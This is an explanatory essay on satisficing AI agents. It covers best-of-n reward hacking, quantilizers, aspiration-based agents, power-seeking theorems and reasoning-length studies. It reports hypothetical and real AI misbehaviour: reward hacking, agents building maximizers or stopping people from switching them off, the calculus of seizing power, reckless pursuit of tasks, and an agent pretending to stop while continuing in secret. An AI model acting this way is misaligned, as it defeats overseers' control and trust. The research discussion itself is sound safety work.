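Technical aids have a mixed record. Injecting a dye that makes possible abnormalities stand out increased the number of misses, possibly because the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image. Software that marked suspicious areas made no difference in one study, though these tests came before today's AI systems. Eye-tracking has shown more promise. Radiologists improved when researchers showed them the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. This gives them a specific reason to look again and helps with the many abnormalities they look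 at but fail to recognize.

In laboratory searches, removing the first target has worked best. People who later saw the same display without the target they had already found detected the remaining one as often as if it had always been the only target. Adamo and colleagues suggest testing a version for medical images, in which software hides each abnormality once the radiologist has marked it.

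## Building artificial agents that stop at good enough

The radiologists who missed a second abnormality might have found it by searching longer, but designers of artificial agents also worry about searches that go on too long. An agent usually searches for a high value of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designer wants, and beyond some point a higher value can mean a worse result.

Suppose a company trains a scoring program on customers' ratings, and customers tend to prefer answers that sound confident. The highest-scoring of ten ordinary answers is probably good, but the highest-scoring of ten thousand may be an extremely confident answer that is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. An agent that stopped searching once an answer scored well enough might avoid it.

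### When more candidates make the answer worse

A common way to improve a language model's answers, called best-of-*n*, is to have it write *n* of them, score each with a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer), and return the highest-scoring one. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that if the reward model is imperfect, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls as *n* grows.

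Suppose any score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An answer's true quality equals its score, except that answers scoring above 0.95 exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth nothing. The average true quality of the chosen answer is then

*n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.95<sup>*n* + 1</sup>

| Answers compared | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
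| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The company does best with four candidates. With fifty, the answer scores almost perfectly but is worthless more than nine times in ten. This is worse than the optimizer's curse, which makes a chooser expect too much but doesn't necessarily make her choose badly.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows. (It may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before it rises.) A designer therefore has only one peak to look for, and their HedgeTune method finds it as follows:

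1. Collect a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a score for true quality, perhaps from a much more expensive model.
2. Rank the answers by proxy score.
3. For each *n*, calculate how often best-of-*n* would pick an answer of each rank, and so the average true quality it would achieve.
4. Choose the *n* at which one more candidate would neither raise nor lower that average.

The house seller who paid for each offer also stopped when another would bring no net gain. She stopped because each offer cost money, but here extra candidates do harm even if they are free.

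Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, treating the scores of an established reward model as true quality. When reward hacking occurred, tuning *n* kept the result at its peak. They also tried soft selection, which picks an answer at random but favours those with high scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, well-tuned soft selection beat best-of-*n* by about 10% once *n* reached about 50.

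*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect on average in simulated robots. The control program proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator predicted which would make the most progress without breaking safety rules. The researchers then added errors to the simulator. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the improvement seen with an accurate simulator, which reached 49.8%. Searching more candidates lowered success on some tasks. When the robot had to hand over a soda, it succeeded in five runs out of ten with 5 candidates and one out of ten with 75, though the researchers chose to report this task because it showed a strong effect.

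They also tried discarding every action the simulator predicted would be unsafe. In the same set of decisions, the number of unsafe actions that passed this filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more actions that only looked safe. Soft selection raised safe completion by one to four percentage points, depending on the type of error.

Combining several reward models also reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant of best-of-*n* and prove that it eliminates reward hacking when success is measured by how often an answer wins pairwise comparisons.

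Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict where a proxy will break down, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. HedgeTune does not refute their argument, because it requires someone to measure true quality first. Suppose only one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw. A test sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing none, so the company would see no reason to stop. A search through 10,000 candidates would find at least one such answer 63% of the time.

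### An agent content with any plan above a threshold

The simplest satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one with a threshold of nine paperclips. It meets this threshold once it is 90% sure it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Such an agent may still pick an extreme plan, because the threshold rules out only plans that achieve too little. A 1% chance of 900 paperclips also averages nine, and turning a whole city into a paperclip factory easily exceeds the threshold. This objection assumes that the designer hasn't specified which satisfactory plan the agent takes. In Simon's model, the chooser takes the first satisfactory plan she finds, so an agent that examines ordinary plans first will probably choose one.

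Armstrong raises a different objection, that the agent may turn itself into a maximizer or build one. For an agent that wants nine paperclips, the easiest method may be to build a machine that makes as many as possible, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to stop the machine at nine. A commenter on his post describes a case where becoming a maximizer is the only way to reach the threshold. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. She knows she would take the nine, so her expected prize is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the nine, and her expected prize rises to (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

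This argument applies only to an agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents. Sally's case also depends on her applying the threshold afresh at each decision. If she could commit to a whole strategy beforehand, she could plan to refuse the nine paperclips, although she would then be acting like a maximizer. The argument fails if a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, because she then expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself.

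In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent that values only the first nine paperclips can never be completely certain it has succeeded, so it may keep acting to become surer. If it is 99.9% sure that it has nine paperclips and another count would make it 99.95% sure, it will count again. It might also make spares, or stop people from switching it off before it has finished checking.

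This objection assumes that the agent maximizes its probability of success and loses nothing by continuing. An agent that needs only 90% certainty would stop. So would one whose penalty for each further count is larger than the 0.05 percentage points that the count adds. But the designer would then have to set a suitable penalty for every harmful thing the agent might do to become surer, which is as hard as writing a perfect score.

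### Quantilizers

A threshold doesn't specify where the agent's plans come from. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) addressed this in a paper for a 2016 workshop by proposing the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Her abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that is told to win money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

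Suppose the designer trusts the distribution of trades that human traders make. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could work like this:

1. It draws 10,000 possible trades, each as likely as it would be for a human trader.
2. It ranks them by expected profit.
3. It picks one at random from the top 100.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the traders. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer limited to trades that a human might make.

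The agent keeps a fraction *q* of the distribution and scales it up to fill the whole, so no trade becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. As long as harm is never negative, this gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

If one human trade in a million causes a crash, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 trades. It reaches that rate only if every trade that causes a crash is also among the most profitable 1%. The limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which trades are dangerous. A maximizer has no such limit, because if the most profitable trade causes a crash, it will make that trade every time.

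Best-of-*n* has a similar limit, since picking the best of 100 random trades makes any one trade at most 100 times as likely to be chosen. Under the same limit, the quantilizer's choice ranks slightly higher on average, above 99.5% of human trades compared with 99.0% for best-of-100.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a related idea to an agent whose reward readings are wrong in some situations. The agent tries every situation, then settles in one picked at random from those with high readings. If 2 out of 100 high readings are false, the agent has a 2% chance of settling in a situation with a false reading. A maximizer would choose such a situation whenever its reading was the highest.

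#### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one human trade in 1,000 contributes to a crash, up to one in ten trades by a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how a designer could estimate their expected harm. It also warns that a designer who keeps lowering *q* may see performance improve until the agent suddenly fails. One writer in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is "an open problem".

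Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If each trade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, 10,000 independent trades have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Human traders with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk per trade would have a 1% chance over the same number of trades.

Harm that takes several steps is even more dangerous. Suppose a crash requires a sequence of three unusual steps, and traders take each one 1% of the time, so they complete the sequence once in a million attempts. If those steps look the most profitable, an agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 will take all three every time. An agent that quantilizes whole three-step plans will choose the sequence at most 1 in 10,000 times, but its designer needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

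*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to ensure that the agents it builds are also quantilizers, so Armstrong's worry about building a maximizer remains. But the bound also applies to that action. If people almost never build dangerous maximizers, a quantilizer that chooses among whole plans will rarely build one either.

### Aiming for a range on several measures

A quantilizer still ranks actions on a single scale where more is better. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that aims for a set of acceptable results on several measures. For example, a user might ask it to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

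The method is easiest to follow with one measure, such as a factory's weekly output. Suppose an agent runs a factory that should produce 10 tonnes this week on average. Depending on what it does next, it can average 12 to 20 tonnes if it starts with overtime, or 2 to 8 if it starts with maintenance.

1. The agent picks a first action on any grounds the designer likes, such as safety. Suppose it picks overtime.
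2. It finds the reachable total closest to its target, which is 12 tonnes.
3. Because 12 is too high, it looks for an action that errs in the other direction. Maintenance can bring the total to 8.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that give the right average. Here each has a probability of one half.
5. If overtime comes up, it aims for 12 tonnes from then on, not 20, and repeats the procedure at the next decision.

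If a first action could lead to exactly 10 tonnes, the agent could take it and keep its target. With more than one measure, the agent works out a few reference plans (three for two measures, four for three) and mixes actions to reach results between those of the plans.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average result will be acceptable if the user's request is achievable. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average, so the factory agent might make 12 tonnes or 8 but never 10, and a limit of one accident a year on average permits a 1% chance of 100 accidents. Users can partly avoid this by limiting the probability of particular events, such as any accident at all.

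The free choice in the first step can be used to favour safer actions. Safety could be judged by how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder, or by how far its behaviour departs from a default learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing such measures, since pushing any of them to an extreme could have unintended consequences too. They suggest choosing at random, with safer actions more likely. The experiments they describe in detail tested how quickly the algorithm finds its reference plans, so it remains unknown whether these agents would be safer in practice.

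### Setting minimums for a language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one score for a language model's answers, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. To find a suitable minimum, the researchers had GPT-4 judge answers with harmlessness scores from −36 to 0. It judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so they saw little need to raise the score much further.

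A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, SITAlign does the following:

1. It takes ten likely next tokens.
2. For each token, it estimates how the finished answer would score on every measure.
3. It calculates how much weight each minimum needs. A minimum that the answer would meet anyway gets none.
4. It picks a token, favouring those with a high weighted total but staying close to the model's usual choices.

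On one set of safety questions, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness by 22.3% on GPT-4's measure of helpfulness. The other method scored higher on harmlessness, so SITAlign gained helpfulness by accepting a lower level of safety that its designers considered sufficient. Whether this tradeoff is good depends on how much harm the remaining bad answers could do.

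SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it could exploit flaws in that score. SITAlign's designers leave open whether minimums help against reward hacking. The robot experiments give reason to doubt that they do, because unsafe actions passed a safety minimum more often as the number of candidates grew.

### When the target is out of reach

A designer who sets a threshold must also decide what the agent should do if it can't reach it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed an agent that gives each action the value

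number of past tries × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

and takes the action with the highest value. Suppose it has tried action A seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and action B twice, with an average of 0.6. If its aspiration level is 0.7, A is worth 7 × (−0.3) = −2.1 and B is worth 2 × (−0.1) = −0.2, so it explores B. If its level is 0.3, A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.6, so it stays with the familiar action even though B looks better. They prove that the agent will eventually settle on an action above its aspiration level if there is one.

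Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested what happens when no option meets the agent's aspiration level. They gave the agent eight options and an aspiration level of 1, which would require a reward every time. The agent never settled on an option, and its losses compared with always taking the best option grew steadily. A version that lowered its aspiration level in response to results lost much less.

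This research is about how animals and people choose rather than AI safety, but it bears on the design of artificial agents. An agent with an impossible target may keep trying unfamiliar actions, which is a problem if some of them are dangerous. Letting the agent lower its target could fix this for a production goal, but it would be a poor fix for a safety minimum, because the agent could then meet the minimum by lowering it.

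### Power-seeking without maximizing

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in some simple environments, most goals give a maximizer reason to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to many agents that do not maximize.

They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man now, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death is the best ending in two of them, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four.

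Now suppose a satisficer picks at random among endings worth at least 5. When death is worth 10 or 5, it dies half the time, and when death is worth 0, it never dies. Averaged over the six assignments, it survives two-thirds of the time, as the maximizer does. An agent that picked any ending at random would do the same. All three tend to survive because there are more ways to survive than to die, not because of how hard they optimize.

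The general theorem applies to retargetable agents. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if, whenever one setting of its goal leads it to choose the smaller set of outcomes, swapping values around produces another setting that leads it to choose the larger set. An agent that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, because a general-purpose system must be able to pursue many goals.

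Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a result for quantilizers that assumes every option is equally likely in the agent's starting distribution. Starting from a trusted distribution can change the conclusion. If 99.9% of the plans people would choose leave a machine's off switch working, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that chooses among those plans will leave the switch working at least 99% of the time, whatever the quantilizer's goal.

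These theorems are weak evidence about what any particular AI system will do. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the values, and developers don't pick goals that way. If they deliberately train a system to accept being switched off, the number of other goals they could have given it is little evidence of whether they will succeed. Turner and Tadepalli also note that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues the reward. Their formal definition of power is about keeping options open, as Pac-Man does by avoiding the ghost, and they describe the step from there to taking power from people as speculation.

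A modest goal could make conflict less attractive. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a satisficer might make small requests that people are likely to grant, rather than provoke opposition by trying to take over the world. But if people planned to switch it off before it reached its target, it could have the same reason as a maximizer to stop them.

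## Judging whether more capable AI agents will stop at good enough

Some people expect capable AI systems to settle for good enough even if nobody designs them to, because capable humans do. The argument has three steps:

1. The most capable agents we know, such as experts, commanders and executives, do not maximize.
2. So an agent can be very capable without maximizing.
3. So a very capable AI system need not maximize either.

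Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is weak, because saying that more capable AI agents "need not" optimize leaves open how likely they are to stop at good enough. Birds show that something can fly without a propeller, but an engineer in 1900 who expected aircraft to fly without one would have been wrong.

Grace (2022) comes close to making this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Exact maximizing would take more computation than any physical system has, so she uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pursues goals without maximizing exactly, including humans. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a related reason. An agent that looked for the best way around every possible obstacle would never finish, because each solution brings new obstacles. For example, a builder who replaces wood with metal to avoid termites then has to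 worry about rust.

Grace imagines a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She thinks many useful systems could be less like maximizers than humans are. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North", and those rules wouldn't lead it to look for strange new methods. Customers might also prefer such systems if maximizers do damage whenever their goal is slightly wrong, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules.

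But Grace does not find the comparison with humans very comforting, because she thinks humans are already similar enough to maximizers "to be alarming". An agent that only approximates maximizing can still be formidable, as chess programs are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that for many goals, approximate maximizing is the most any agent can manage. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) stresses that language models are not safe just because they don't maximize.

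### The case against lazy AI

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects human satisficing as evidence that more capable AI agents will stop at good enough. Its page *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes people who say they have no vast ambitions. These people may well agree to wipe out malaria if a friendly genie could do it without unwelcome side effects. On this view, they were never easily satisfied, and only the effort held them back. A smarter agent can achieve more with the same effort, so the same laziness would restrain it less.

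A lazy person might also create a harder-working servant if that were easy, much like Armstrong's satisficer that builds a maximizer. A second page, *Can we just make it lazy?*, adds that companies have little reason to sell lazy AI because their customers want AI that works hard.

The genie example shows that some human restraint comes from the effort of acting. But someone with a genie could still wish for the end of malaria and then stop, like Slote's fairy-tale hero who asked only for enough money, so the example doesn't show that people want as much as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that pushing the world in one direction is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to work than pushing a little and then stopping. They therefore expect training for restraint to produce only "a surface patch". Their prediction is about superintelligent systems, and nobody can yet test it on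 one.

### When thinking becomes cheap

If people stop searching because of what it costs, lower computing costs should make a machine hold out for a better option. How much better depends on what the search involves. Suppose an agent is looking for a business plan, each plan is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $5,000, and evaluating one costs $100. By the reservation-value formula, the agent should accept the first plan worth at least $4,000. The table shows what happens if thinking becomes free but testing a plan on customers does not.

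| What the $100 paid for | New cost per plan | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $99 of thinking and $1 of testing | $1 | $4,900 |
| $1 of thinking and $99 of testing | $99 | $4,005 |

Human restraint is therefore a poor guide to how AI will behave in work that is mostly thinking, such as mathematics, but a better one where the agent must wait for experiments, materials or other people.

Programming is also mostly thinking. *The peril of laziness lost* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who worries that language models lack an engineer's desire to save effort later. Cantrill writes that "work costs nothing to an LLM", so a model left unchecked will make systems "larger, not better".

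Chips and electricity still cost money, but an agent will take that cost into account only if its designers make it do so. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of AI agents and traces it partly to the way computers run programs. An operating system can limit a program's time or memory, but it can't weigh the resources needed to continue against the value of the goal, as tiredness roughly helps people do.

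### When the measure is imperfect

If people stop searching at a good enough option because the world is uncertain or their measure of success is imperfect, a faster AI agent has the same reason to stop until it gets better data or a better measure. A capable agent might get either one by running its own experiments.

However, this reason applies only to an agent that cares about something beyond the measure. Suppose a sales manager gets a bonus for every unit shipped and realizes she could ship more by sending customers goods they will return. She may hold back because she cares about the company. An agent that cares only about units shipped has no reason to hold back, because by its own standard nothing has gone wrong, even though its designer has a reason to stop it.

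Training complicates this, because an agent doesn't necessarily learn to pursue the score its developers used. Maier and colleagues point out that training never achieves its objective exactly, because the model has a limited size, it learns from a limited sample, and developers end the training before it finds the best settings. For example, a program that learned to recognize insects in photographs full of leaves may fail when the background changes. So a system trained to maximize a score will not quite maximize it, but nothing ensures that this imprecision will make it more restrained.

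### How training changes when a model stops

Whether an agent stops at good enough may depend on its training rather than its capability. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards, by training it to follow instructions and rewarding answers that people prefer. If that is right, two equally capable systems that were trained differently could stop at very different points.

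*Meta-R1*, by Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), reports results that support this. The paper compares versions of a language model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the number of tokens it writes measures how long it reasoned. The results are averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to AIME 2024, a hard competition exam with 30 questions.

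| Version of the model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,691 | 84.0% | 64.4% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 6,698 | 81.7% | 65.8% |
| Also penalized for length | 3,573 | 80.7% | 55.0% |
| Rewarded more for reaching correct answers earlier | 3,194 | 84.7% | 64.4% |

These versions began as the same model, but one ended up reasoning for twice as long as another. The length penalty cut the average length on school problems from 2,129 tokens to 775 with no loss of accuracy, so the original model had been reasoning for too long. On the exam, the same penalty led to about three fewer correct answers out of 30, which suggests that the model now stopped too early. Rewarding early correct answers avoided that loss and used even fewer tokens. Training can therefore improve a model's stopping point as well as make it stop sooner.

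#### Stopping a model from outside

Some methods, such as DEER, end a model's reasoning early without retraining it. DEER stops the model once it is confident enough in a trial answer, so the required confidence works like an aspiration level. It saved tokens on both models that Dong and colleagues tested. Average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.9% on the 14-billion-parameter model but fell from 87.4% to 82.9% on the 32-billion-parameter model. Confidence can be a poor guide to when a model should stop, as it is for people.

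Meta-R1 uses a second language model as a supervisor:

1. The supervisor rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, then chooses a strategy and a limit on the number of reasoning steps.
2. It watches for frequent use of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which may mean that the reasoning has gone wrong.
3. If it finds an error, it inserts advice into the model's reasoning.
4. When the steps run out, it makes the model give its best answer.

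On the smaller model, Meta-R1 used 33% fewer tokens and raised average accuracy to 85.7%. Dong and colleagues call its last step "satisficing termination", borrowing Herbert Simon's term. But the supervisor doesn't check whether the answer is good enough, so the rule is closer to a time limit. The supervisor's advice may also explain some of the improvement.

#### Whether more capable models stop better

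Both models used more tokens on harder tasks. The smaller one used about five times as many on the exam as on school problems. The larger model was more accurate and also stopped sooner, using 875 tokens to the smaller model's 2,129 on school problems and 9,347 to its 11,099 on the exam. The strongest chess players can likewise sometimes judge a position with less search. But Meta-R1 still cut the larger model's tokens by 28% without reducing its average accuracy, so the larger model too had been using more tokens than it needed. One pair of models is also too few to establish a trend.

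### Long runs and scattered errors

A model that reasons for longer does not necessarily pursue its goal more steadily. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models each task at least 30 times and split their errors into bias and variance, as in the café example. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a coding agent has to pass two software tests. If it passes each one at random half the time, variance makes up half of its error. If it always passes one and always fails the other, it passes the same number of tests on average, but variance makes up none of its error.

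Hägele and colleagues tested models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on tasks that included difficult science questions and repairs to real software. Errors were more scattered on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, errors were also more scattered in the longer ones, even though long and short attempts succeeded about equally often.

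This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered errors. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused, much as a chess grandmaster takes longer over a position she doesn't recognize. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became somewhat less scattered.

Hägele and colleagues also compared different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. On easy questions, the larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though the trend was noisy. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

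But their measure can make a better agent look worse. If the coding agent improves from passing each test 50% of the time to 90%, variance's share of its error rises from 50% to 90%. Exam questions and software repairs also give a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own, and developers have since released much more capable models.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This fits the argument from humans, but the survey recorded only impressions, and people know far more about a celebrity's inconsistencies than an animal's.

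### What stopping and persisting reveal

Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that some of its Claude models had pursued their tasks recklessly. How long an agent persists may not show how intensely it cares about its goal or how easily it is satisfied.

How long a coding agent works doesn't by itself show whether it tends to settle for good enough. One agent may stop after 20 minutes because it has reached a token limit, because its training penalized long answers, or because it wrongly judged the task complete. Another may run all night because it was told to make every test pass and one test has a fault it can't repair. With each other's instructions and limits, the first agent might run all night and the second might stop early.

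An agent's written reasoning can also mislead. When Meta-R1 ends a run, it inserts the words "I have finished thinking" into the model's reasoning. Someone who read the transcript without knowing this would think the model had decided to stop.

An observer can learn more by changing the conditions, as in the four tests for people. The observer could raise the token limit, penalize the agent for each step, or tell it that its current result is good enough. If the agent stops when told this, it had probably kept going because of its instructions. If it pretends to stop and continues in secret, the observer has a much stronger reason to worry about its goals.

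Repeating the task also helps. If 30 runs end in the same unwanted result, they probably have a common cause, though that cause could be a misunderstanding rather than a goal. Varied results don't rule out a goal, because an agent may try different routes to the same end.

### Whether agents seek power by default

An agent with modest goals might still want power to achieve them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent when we don't know its goals. He represents its choices as a tree of decisions and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent has more power if it can produce a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. He gives it random goals, so it is as likely to favour one outcome as another, and assumes it always maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their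 probabilities.

The agent is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the extra power would help with any goal, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose that option and accept at least a small risk to get it.

Real choices usually involve giving something up. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule out any one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make any one three times as likely as each of the others.

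| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are good) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one outcome is good) | 11% | 25% |

The easily pleased agent rules out the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent favours the one outcome it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

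Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is easier to analyse. It tempts most agents of this kind, unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a lot by seeking it. Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 90% chance of success, success guarantees the agent what it wants, and failure leaves it with nothing. The agent should make the attempt if its chance of getting what it wants by ordinary means is 5%, but not if that chance is 95%.

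Grace similarly argues that controlling the universe might improve her own chances of romance, but would take an absurd amount of effort and resources. She agrees that taking over would be easier for an AI system, but asks whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any topping the others suggest. Each friend then has complete power over the order. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and will not give way.

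#### If the agent does not maximize expected utility

A common defence of Tarsney's assumption that agents maximize expected utility is that anyone can exploit agents that don't, so training will remove them. Tarsney is sceptical of this defence, and his proofs don't apply without the assumption. A satisficer that can meet its threshold under either option may take whichever it considers first. If it can already get what it needs, it also has no reason to give anything up or take a risk for extra power.

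A satisficer will still choose the more powerful option if only that one meets its threshold. Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers many agents that don't maximize, so these agents may still tend to keep their options open. Dropping the assumption that agents maximize therefore weakens the prediction that they will make sacrifices for power, but it doesn't show that they will avoid power.

An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider such an aversion no more likely than an attraction to power. But he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Developers could try to train this aversion into a system, though they would still have to find out whether it lasts when the system has a real chance of gaining power.
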